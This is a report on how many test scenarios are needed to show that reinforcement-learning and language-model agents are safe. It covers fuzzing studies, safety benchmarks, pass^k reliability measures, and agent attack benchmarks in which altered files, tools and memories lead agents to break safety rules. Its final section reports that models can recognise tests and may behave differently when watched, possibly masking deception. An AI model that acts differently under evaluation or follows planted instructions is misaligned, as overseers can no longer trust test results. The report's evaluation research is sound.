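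In adaptive stress testing, a second reinforcement-learning agent searches for failures. It controls disturbances such as sensor errors, gusts of wind or the movements of other cars, and earns reward when the tested agent fails. It loses reward for choosing improbable disturbances, so its training favours more likely ways to cause failure.

The same kind of control can speed up a driving test. The tester makes simulated drivers brake hard or cut in more often than real drivers do, then uses importance weights to correct for the difference. These weights can become extreme over a long drive, as they can in the Dejavu method for approving robots.

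### How much better is fuzzing than random testing?

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on three tasks. MountainCar is a simple problem in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. BipedalWalker is a two-legged robot on rough ground, and CARLA is a detailed driving simulator. Each method ran five times on each task, for 12 hours each time.

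They counted a scenario only if a second, more reliable agent could complete it, which removes impossible scenarios. The check also removes any possible scenario that happens to defeat both agents, so it may hide failures that are common to many agents. The table gives the average number of distinct crashes, with crashes as a share of all scenarios tried in brackets:

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
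|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, but random testing came second on the two simpler ones. Random testing gets through more scenarios because it spends no time deciding what to try next. Guidance slowed the more elaborate methods down. G-Model uses a diffusion model, like those in image generators, to create unusual scenarios, and CureFuzz trains a network to recognise novelty. On the simpler tasks, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also ran out of scenarios to alter well before the 12 hours were up. Guidance helped more in CARLA, although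 the number of crashes that MDPFuzz and QDFuzz found there varied so much between repetitions that their exact ranking is uncertain.

The number of crashes is an incomplete measure, because Kang and colleagues count two crashes as distinct if either the starting scenario or the agent's path differs. When they grouped the CARLA crashes by how the car behaved, those from MDPFuzz fell into only two groups, compared with an average of about six for random testing and ten for G-Model. Different methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting scenarios, so a developer who used only one would miss many failures that another could find.

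The tested agents failed in 1.1 to 7.2 per cent of random scenarios, so the study can't show which method would be best for an agent that fails once in 100,000. In 12 hours, random testing ran about 627,000 scenarios in MountainCar but only 2,377 in CARLA. An agent that fails once in 100,000 scenarios would fail about six times in the MountainCar test, but would have a 98 per cent chance of not failing at all in the CARLA test.

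### Why an unsuccessful search gives no failure rate

If a search finds no failures, the agent may be very safe or the search may have missed the scenarios where it fails. A random test avoids this ambiguity because the tester knows how likely each kind of scenario was to appear. A fuzzing program chooses each scenario based on earlier results, and usually doesn't record how likely that scenario was in the original distribution. Without those probabilities, the tester can't calculate importance weights, so 10,000 clean scenarios from a search don't support the 0.03 per cent bound on the failure rate that 10,000 random ones would.

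A fall in the number of failures found can be equally misleading. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on crashes that QDFuzz had found, which mainly made its crashes harder for QDFuzz to find. When they ran the searches again, QDFuzz found 41.5 per cent fewer crashes than before, but MDPFuzz found 31 per cent more. On 1,000 random scenarios, the robot's failure rate was 1.9 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent before retraining, a difference that chance could easily explain.

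Importance sampling accounts for the probabilities, but it doesn't make a clean run stronger evidence than a clean random test unless the tester trusts the predictor. Suppose the floor robot passes all 1,000 scenarios in the test where half the layouts have a hazard beside the start. The upper bound on its failure rate in that test is 0.3 per cent. The other layouts are about twice as common in the original distribution as in the test, so the bound on *p* doubles to 0.6 per cent. A random test of 1,000 scenarios would have given 0.3 per cent. Drawing dangerous layouts more often makes the estimate more precise when the failures are where the tester expects them, but a clean run doesn't show whether they are.

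A search that exposes a weakness can help show that an agent is too dangerous. The tester works out how common such scenarios are, then runs the agent on a random sample of them. If one layout in 1,000 has a hazard beside the start, and the robot fails half of those, its overall failure rate is at least 0.05 per cent, however well it does on the others. The robot therefore misses a target of 0.01 per cent, but this result doesn't settle whether it meets a target of 1 per cent.

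### Using search and random tests together

Searching for failures is most useful before the acceptance test. The developer can search with several methods, retrain the agent and search again, then freeze the policy and test it on new, randomly drawn scenarios. Scenarios from the search don't count towards the clean run, because they come from a different distribution.

A buyer who expects to test many agents can also keep a collection of hard scenarios and use it to reject bad agents quickly. One agent may fail a scenario that another finds easy, so in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) select scenarios using a group of agents. They discard any scenario that the whole group fails, since it may be impossible, and score the rest by the share of agents that fail. To keep the collection varied, they sort the scenarios by the resulting behaviour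 and keep only the hardest of each type. These collections exposed more weaknesses than those selected with a single agent. The buyer would need to keep the scenarios secret or replace them regularly.

The random test still limits what the tester can claim. If the tester can run only 30,000 random scenarios, the strongest possible claim is that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. A thorough search that finds no failures may give the buyer good reason to think the true rate is lower, but the buyer can put a number on it only by accepting an assumption about how many of the agent's failures such a search would have found.

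## How many scenarios do benchmarks and safety standards ask for?

Published safety benchmarks use far fewer than 30,000 scenarios. One standard protocol runs each agent for 20 episodes and scores it by its average cost, without counting how many episodes had no violations.

### What the benchmarks measure

Safety Gym, the set of environments that introduced the floor robot, established the usual measures. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) lists them as the trained agent's average reward and average cost, plus a cost rate during training, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps.

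Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, also uses averages. When Ji and colleagues compared their training library with older ones, they based each result on 10 evaluation iterations and at least three training runs with different random seeds. They divided the average cost by a limit of 25 and counted a ratio of 1 or less as compliant. Compliance sometimes depended on which library was used to train the agent. On the floor with eight hazards, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 1.50 times the limit with their library and 0.77 times the limit with OpenAI's older one.

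DSRL is a benchmark for agents that learn from recorded data instead of by trial and error. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, follow its standard protocol to test a new method, FOCAL, on 26 tasks. They train three agents per task, run each for 20 episodes, and call the method safe if the average cost is within the task's limit, which is 10 for tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the rest. An agent could spend 190 steps in a hazard in one episode, avoid hazards in the other 19, and still meet the limit of 10 with an average of 9.5.

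Averaging over training runs can also hide an unsafe agent. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards, FOCAL's average cost was 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three runs. Costs can't be negative, so one agent must have averaged nearly twice the limit while the other two had almost no cost. FOCAL still counts as safe on this task. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol measures average cost and does not show that an agent avoids every unsafe state.

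Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to a consecutive-scenario test. They train ten agents with each method, run each agent for 1,000 episodes, and report the share of episodes without a violation. The two tasks are keeping a vehicle in its lane and flying a four-rotor drone through a vertical loop without going above 3 metres. Both are designed so that the path the agent is rewarded for following leaves the safe area.

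In a fourth protocol, from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) run each agent for 100 episodes and average the cost of the worst ten.

The last column below shows the most that each protocol could establish about a single agent, assuming that the agent had no violations, the episodes were independent, and each Safety-Gymnasium iteration was one episode.

| Protocol | Episodes per agent | Training runs | What counts as safe | Best possible upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
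|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 10 | 3 or more | Average cost of at most 25 | 26% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 20 | 3 | Average cost of at most 10 or 5 | 14% |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 100 | Mostly 3 | Average cost of the worst ten episodes at most 25 | 3.0% |
| Yun and colleagues | 1,000 | 10 | No violation during the episode | 0.30% |

CORE-RL, with 10,000 episodes per agent, is well above all of these.

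Pooling the three DSRL agents gives 60 episodes. If all 60 were clean, the upper bound on the agents' average failure rate would be 4.9 per cent. But a buyer who receives only one agent would have just 20 episodes of evidence about it, and the bound would be 14 per cent.

The results from Yun and colleagues show that an agent can pass a short test even if it sometimes fails. MPS, an earlier method also designed for provable safety, kept the vehicle in its lane in 97.8 per cent of episodes. An agent with that success rate has a 64 per cent chance of completing 20 episodes without a violation, but almost no chance of completing 1,000 without one.

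Yun and colleagues' own method, PS2-RL, had no violations in 10,000 episodes on either task. The main evidence for its safety, however, is a mathematical proof. PS2-RL checks every proposed action against a model of the vehicle or drone. If the action could lead to a situation that a backup controller cannot recover from, PS2-RL replaces it with the closest action that avoids this. The proof shows that the resulting agent stays safe from every starting state in a certain region, provided that the model is accurate.

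A conventional agent with a heavy penalty for violations also had no violations in the lane-keeping task, without any such proof. On the drone task, it broke the height limit in about 0.1 per cent of episodes, by at most 4 millimetres. The proof for PS2-RL also depends on the action check. When the researchers removed the check from trained drone agents, no episodes were safe.

### Comparing algorithms and certifying agents

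One defence of average-cost benchmarks is that they are meant to compare training algorithms, which doesn't require certifying any one agent. Ji and colleagues say they built Safety-Gymnasium to help researchers evaluate and compare safety performance. Average cost is a reasonable measure for that purpose, since it shows whether one algorithm usually incurs less cost than another. But a reader may wrongly take "safe" in a results table to mean that the agent is ready to use.

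Judging an algorithm also requires many trained policies, because results can vary widely between training runs. In the lane-keeping task, agents trained with the SAC-Lagrangian algorithm were safe in 30 per cent of episodes overall, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for a typical training run's success rate was 0 to 67 per cent.

Three training runs can prove little about how often an algorithm produces unsafe agents. Even if a researcher knew for certain that all three trained agents were safe, the zero-failure formula shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the algorithm produces unsafe agents in up to 63 per cent of training runs. Ten safe agents out of ten would lower that bound to 26 per cent, and 100 out of 100 would lower it to 3 per cent.

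In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers often can't do enough training runs for a rigorous comparison. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic tasks and treated the results as the true distribution of scores. They drew 1,000 smaller experiments of each size from these results and checked how often the usual 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true values.

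When every task had equal weight, the intervals needed around 100 training runs per combination to be reliable. Even then, they were about 0.15 wide on average, on a scale where scores mostly fall between 0 and 1. Another way of weighting the tasks gave reliable intervals with fewer runs, but only because they were so wide that they couldn't distinguish between the algorithms. Jordan and colleagues point out that many highly cited papers use one, three or five runs, and estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing.

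In the drone task, training one PS2-RL agent took about 13 hours on a single graphics processor, so training 100 would take about eight weeks on the same machine. Jordan and colleagues recommend supplementing benchmarks with controlled experiments on why an algorithm works, which can give useful answers with less computation. They found such experiments in about 35 per cent of the papers they surveyed from a major 2022 conference, while 91 per cent of the papers with experiments compared performance.

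Their argument doesn't justify a short acceptance test, because most of the expense comes from training new agents. A buyer testing one finished agent in a simulator can run thousands more episodes without further training.

### How bad are the worst episodes?

Tetteh and Fleming use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes. Suppose an agent has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a limit of 25, but its CVaR is 100. They call an agent "tail-safe" if its CVaR is within the limit that normally applies to the average.

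They first tested five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, drawing a new layout for every episode. PointGoal1 is the floor with eight hazards, PointGoal2 is a harder version, and in PointButton1 the robot has to reach and press a series of buttons. No combination was tail-safe. These are some of the results:

| Algorithm and task | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst ten episodes |
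|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS, PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |

Despite the paper's title, only one of the nine combinations in this part of the study, CPO on PointGoal1, was safe on average. Its worst ten episodes accounted for nearly three-quarters of its total cost. The other eight combinations exceeded the limit on average, so an ordinary benchmark would already have shown that they were unsafe.

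A later experiment shows more clearly how an average can hide bad episodes. In PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal, agents trained with the researchers' own method, OQ-SAC, had an average cost of 20 across all episodes and 204 across the worst tenth (the CVaR), so nearly all of the cost came from that tenth. The agents' average reward was slightly below zero, so they weren't doing the task in the remaining episodes either.

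### Can training control the worst episodes?

Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter training on the hazard tasks:

- The agent pursues reward only where it predicts that it can avoid a violation, and otherwise concentrates on safety.
- The agent can see how much of its cost budget is left, and receives a penalty instead of reward once it has overspent.
- The training program sets the penalty for cost according to the worst recent episodes.
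- The agent predicts a range of possible costs for each action and avoids actions whose worst outcomes are expensive.

The researchers compared 17 agents on PointGoal1, including one trained without a cost limit, and none was tail-safe. As the penalties increased, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst ten episodes still had an average cost of more than about 130. Results on PointButton1 were similar.

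Simulated running robots with a speed limit were much easier to control. OQ-SAC produced tail-safe agents in every training run on three of the four running tasks. On the fourth, four of the five agents were tail-safe, and the other had a CVaR of 28.3, slightly over the limit. Simplified versions of OQ-SAC also produced tail-safe agents on the two running tasks where the researchers tried them, as did some ordinary algorithms when trained to a lower average cost.

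Tetteh and Fleming suggest that training can control the worst episodes when the agent can reliably stay safe and earn a high reward in the same episode. On two of the running tasks, OQ-SAC agents stayed within the limit in at least 99.5 per cent of episodes and earned a high reward. In PointButton1, safe episodes with a high reward were too rare to help.

This explanation is plausible, but it can't be separated from other differences between the two kinds of task, because training controlled the worst episodes in every running task but no navigation task. To look for a pattern within one task, the researchers varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. The CVaR rose from 41 with one hazard to 82 with four, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen, but the result with two hazards didn't fit this trend. Each figure is also uncertain because it comes from a single training run and depends on only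 ten episodes.

A CVaR limit is stricter than a limit on the average, but less strict than requiring every episode to be within the limit. An agent with a cost of 250 in one episode and zero in the other 99 has a CVaR of exactly 25, so it counts as tail-safe, although it would fail a zero-failure test.

### Counting unsafe steps in a row

Two episodes can have the same cost but different patterns of unsafe steps. One robot might clip twelve hazards for one step each, while another drives through a single hazard for twelve steps. Eckel and colleagues propose a measure that distinguishes these cases, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They divide the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, take the highest value in each batch of episodes, and average those values over many batches. In a 1,000-step episode, the first robot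 would score 0.001 and the second 0.012.

The measure is meant for the training period, when the policy is still changing. Eckel and colleagues want to know which algorithms explore safely, and they argue that an agent learns more from brief violations at the edge of a dangerous area than from long ones inside it. However, taking the worst episode in each batch could make comparisons unfair. Two of their five algorithms collect ten episodes at a time and the other three collect one. If each collection counts as a batch, the first two have more chances per batch to record a bad episode.

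A tester could apply the first step to a frozen policy by failing any scenario with more than, say, five unsafe time steps in a row. This rule could work better than a limit on total cost for harms that build up with exposure, such as overheating. It wouldn't suit collisions with people, because even one time step of collision is unacceptable.

### How many trials do robotics researchers run?

Trials on physical robots are slow and wear out the hardware. *RoboPSer* (2026), a study of a robot hand that spins a pen, normally used 50 trials per test but reduced some tests to between 10 and 40 to limit wear and overheating. Many studies use fewer. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands, 89 of which included experiments on physical robots. Nineteen of those 89 didn't report how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that gave a number for each task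 or condition, the median was 15 and the most common number was 10.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) sets a higher standard. To test whether robots learn new tasks better after first training on many others, the Toyota Research Institute team ran 50 physical trials and 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, policy and test condition. The team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power".

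The team also tried to keep the comparison fair. The operators of the physical robots didn't know which policy they were testing. They ran every policy, in random order, from the same starting arrangement before moving on to the next arrangement, so that a change in lighting, for example, would not consistently favour one policy. They recreated each arrangement by matching the live camera view to a transparent image of the intended scene.

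Abuelsamen objects that the team chose 50 and 200 arbitrarily. The team does give one reason for using about 50 trials. Some of its comparisons use a t-test, which assumes that data follow a bell curve. Scores for partly completed tasks don't, but their average over about 50 trials follows one closely enough. This supports using the t-test, but it doesn't show that 50 trials are enough to detect a difference the reader cares about.

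Several other papers calculate how many trials different claims require. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark that uses 10 episodes per task, recommends at least 100 for conclusions about a single task. With 10 episodes, an observed success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on physical robots, calculates how many trials would give much smaller margins, and *Physical AI* gives an example of how many are needed to tell two similar policies apart.

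| Claim | Trials required | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A success rate to within about 10 percentage points | 100 | *RoboLab*, Abuelsamen |
| A success rate to within 5 percentage points | About 380 | *PhAIL* |
| Two policies differ by 20 percentage points | 57 matched pairs | Abuelsamen |
| Two policies differ by 5 percentage points | 600 to 1,500 matched pairs | *PhAIL* |
| Success rates of 60% and 70% are different | About 356 per policy | *Physical AI* |
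| The failure rate is at most 1%, after no failures | 299 | Zero-failure formula |

A matched pair is one trial of each policy from the same starting arrangement. The figure of 57 pairs assumes that the two policies get different results in 30 per cent of pairs, a rate that Abuelsamen says researchers have not measured for robot hands.

Abuelsamen's proposed protocol, which nobody has yet run in full, combines 57 matched trials with 100 trials on unfamiliar objects for each policy and task. Comparing two policies on three tasks would require 942 trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. At the same speed, a 299-scenario acceptance test would take about five hours, and a 2,995-scenario test about 50 hours.

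The best task difficulty for comparing policies also differs from the best for acceptance testing. The TRI team made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50 per cent, because differences between policies are easiest to see there. A consecutive-scenario test instead checks whether failures are rare under the conditions in which the buyer will use the robot. If a policy passed all 50 physical trials, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 5.8 per cent. If it passed all 200 simulated trials, the bound would be 1.5 per cent, but only for the simulator.

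Simulated and physical results can differ in either direction. The TRI team's robots did better in reality than in simulation on two tasks. On one of them, turning a mug upright, the simulator probably stopped some attempts too early, whereas human operators let the physical robot finish. Abuelsamen cites a more extreme case from another study, in which a policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 physical ones.

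### Mistakes in the verdicts

Human scoring errors can outnumber the failures that a strict test is meant to detect. The TRI team had a second group check about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 physical trials, and this group disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31 per cent of cases. At that rate, a 299-scenario test that allows no failures would contain about seven disputed verdicts.

An independent rater rewatched 250 trials from the pen-spinning study and agreed with every original score, but by the zero-failure formula, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. A tester with a target failure rate of 1 per cent should therefore have someone check every verdict, and should decide in advance how to settle disagreements.

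### From safety levels to scenario counts

Safety engineers usually begin with an acceptable failure rate and work out the evidence from there. IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, each level sets a limit on the average probability that the function will fail when called on. The zero-failure formula converts those limits into test lengths:

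| Safety integrity level | Failure probability must be below | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These levels apply to safety functions, so they are only a point of comparison for a learned policy. At 95 per cent confidence, 20 clean episodes would not be enough for even level 1, the lowest. Fifty would be enough for level 1, and 1,000 for level 2. A system can't earn a level through test results alone, because the standard also has requirements for its design and development.

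A buyer who needs a very low rate of harm can add a separate safeguard to the learned policy. Suppose a robot creates a dangerous situation in one scenario out of 100, and a separate emergency stop fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If these failures are independent, harm occurs in one scenario out of 100,000. The buyer could test the policy on 299 scenarios and the stop on 2,995, instead of testing the whole robot on about 300,000. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a component that only just misses its target, so confidence in the combined result is at least 90 per cent. The calculation fails if one fault can affect both parts, such as a fault in a camera they share.

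## Does the test work for language-model agents?

Language models now work as software agents that edit files, run commands and change customer records. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, and testers have begun to give them repeated-trial tests. The arithmetic of a clean run is the same as for the floor robot, but deciding what counts as a new scenario is harder. These agents can also react to things that the floor robot can't, such as the work of other agents or signs that they are being tested.

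*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, who might want to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent has to follow the company's written rules while it looks up orders and changes the database. It passes if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its messages contain the information the customer needed. This check can miss unsafe behaviour, since an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the rules but still passes.

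### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Programmers who use a language model to write code often need only one working answer, so they measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. A shop needs its agent to succeed with every customer. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a task on which the agent fails with probability *p*,

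pass^k = (1 − p)^k

pass@k = 1 − p^k

An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row, and is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts.

Testers don't know *p*, so they run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

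This is correct on average but very noisy for a single task. With ten attempts, the 90 per cent agent gets one of these estimates of pass^8:

| Successes in ten attempts | Estimate of pass^8 | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 35% |
| 9 | 20% | 39% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 19% |
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 7% |

The average is 43 per cent, but no single result is close to it. *AgentWorld* (2026) overlooks this when it concludes from eight successes in ten that the agent has only a 2.2 per cent chance of satisfying eight users in a row. An agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent would satisfy eight in a row 17 per cent of the time. Eight successes in eight would give an estimate of 100 per cent, although the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate for that task would still be 31 per cent.

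Averaging over tasks also makes pass^8 easier than the consecutive-scenario test, which requires a run of passes on different tasks drawn at random. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25 per cent. Its pass^8 would have been 2 per cent if every task had been equally hard for it, but some tasks were easy for the agent and it could repeat them reliably. Its chance of passing eight different tasks drawn at random would be 0.61^8, or 2 per cent.

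An agent's reliability can vary widely from task to task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5 ten attempts at each of a set of desktop computer tasks. It succeeded at least once on about 78 per cent of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36 per cent.

Some developers also use short consecutive rules while improving an agent. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrites the software around a language model and marks a recurring failure as fixed once the failure has been absent from two evaluations in a row. With 15 training episodes in each evaluation, a failure that affects 5 per cent of episodes would be absent from all 30 about 21 per cent of the time. The program also revises the agent between evaluations, so the 30 episodes don't all test the same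 version. The rule is reasonable for deciding what to repair next, because the program reopens a failure that returns, but it would be a weak basis for accepting an agent.

### Consistency and robustness

Repeating one task measures consistency, which is how steadily an agent performs under the same conditions. Robustness is how well it performs when the conditions change. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by the average success rate and calls the result robustness, but the three attempts are all at the same task, so the ratio measures consistency.

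Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the consistency and robustness of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times to measure consistency. To measure robustness, they reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. Most models handled the tool failures and format changes well, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, despite large gains in average success.

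A consistency score can't replace a pass rate. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it for each task as (2 × success rate − 1)², so an agent that fails every attempt gets a perfect score of 1, while one that succeeds four times in five gets 0.36.

Removing randomness from the model doesn't guarantee consistency either. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made three smaller models choose their outputs deterministically, two succeeded three times in a row on more tasks, but the third did so on fewer. Vague instructions caused some of the inconsistency. When the researchers rewrote them to state what the scoring program required, the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 rose from 45 to 58 per cent. Some of the original failures may therefore have been reasonable readings of an unclear request, and a tester should rule out that possibility before rejecting an agent for a single failure.

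They also tried cosmetic changes to the desktop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded three times in a row on 61 per cent of tasks when nothing changed, and on 56 per cent when the desktop looked different in two of the three attempts. The GPT-5 agent's drop, from 45 to 42 per cent, was too small to rule out chance.

Safety benchmarks have largely neglected robustness. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks published up to March 2026. None was mainly about robustness, and seven covered it in part. Twenty-four measured safety but not whether the agent did anything useful, so an agent that refused every request could do well on them.

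The survey also tested 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the safety rankings agreed. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks to carry out, and the safest on AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the data they read. GPT-5.4 scored 4 per cent for unsafe behaviour on AgentHarm and 100 per cent on AgentDojo. The samples were small, with 50 cases per model on AgentHarm, but that gap is too wide to be chance. An unbroken run of passes on one kind of danger is therefore very little evidence that an agent is safe on another.

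### Changing the environment around a fixed task

Two studies published after the survey's search ended vary the environment much more. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) presents 10,513 scenarios in 50 fields of work. Each has a harmless task, a set of safety rules hidden from the agent, and a program that checks whether the agent broke them. The median task takes 97 tool calls. An attacking program changes what the agent encounters, including its files, tools and stored memories, while the task and safety rules stay the same. For example, a tool might keep its name but send data to a different destination.

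Chen and colleagues tested 15 agent programs with five language models each. An attack counted only if both the checking program and a separate language model judged it successful. These are the averages over the 15 programs:

| Language model | Completes the original task | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.0% | 88.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.0% | 87.9% |
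| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 80.8% | 94.6% |

The attacking program learned from each attempt and searched for changes that worked, so its overall success rate of 85.0 per cent does not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Other searches for failures have the same limits. The result does show that an agent can have a high task success rate and still have serious weaknesses.

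Agents took a median of 37 actions between first reading something the attacker had altered and first doing something unsafe, so a test that stopped after 20 actions would have missed most of these failures. Attack success also depended on the program running the model. With Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time against OpenClaw and 65.4 per cent against Copilot CLI, although both programs completed nearly 99 per cent of the original tasks. A pass therefore applies to a model together with the program that runs it.

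*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether agents can adapt when a strategy that used to work stops working. The agents complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The researchers' program, AGNI, starts from a successful attempt and finds a condition the attempt depended on, such as permission to write to a particular folder. It then removes that condition without telling the agent. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the original solution fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once, which excludes impossible tasks.

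Seven models made five attempts at each original and altered task. On the three task collections, with 140, 118 and 87 pairs, average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent, from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent. The table gives some results for the first collection, with the chance of completing ten different tasks in a row if the tester draws them at random:

| Model | Success, original | Success, altered | Ten in a row, original | Ten in a row, altered |
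|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 74% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 57% | 0.8% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 47% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 9% | under 0.001% |

GPT-5.4-mini beats Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but does clearly worse on the altered ones, so a test without such changes could lead a buyer to choose the wrong agent. The changes matter less in use if they are rare. If one task in 20 were altered, GPT-5.5's overall success rate would fall only from 97.0 to 95.9 per cent. An agent fails these tests by not completing a task, which may be harmless.

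The main difficulty was often adapting to the change rather than recognising it. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised it in about 80 per cent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78 per cent and Grok in 47 per cent. Weaker agents more often repeated the command that had just failed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did little to help a small model, Qwen3-8B, adapt to altered tasks. Its success rate rose from 36 to 57 per cent on the original tasks, but only from 7 to 11 per cent on altered ones. When half the training tasks were altered versions, success on new altered tasks reached 29 per cent. Success on a harder collection of tasks reached only 5 per cent, so the benefit of varied training may not extend far beyond the kind of task used in training.

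### Can the agent tell that it is being tested?

All these bounds assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. A language model may detect signs of a test, such as a customer name that looks invented or a suspiciously convenient situation, and act differently. It might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

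Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. A model with this ability may not use it while working on a task.

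Laboratories report that models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

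A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the number of remarks is an imperfect guide. The number can also rise for other reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports an increase of about 30 per cent over an earlier model. Anthropic attributes this mainly to more refusals and to changes in how the model words them.

Evidence conflicts on how much an agent's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which it had little effect on the answers of openly available models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" of more than 1 per cent. Recognition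 therefore doesn't invalidate every test, but a tester can't assume that it is harmless for a particular agent.

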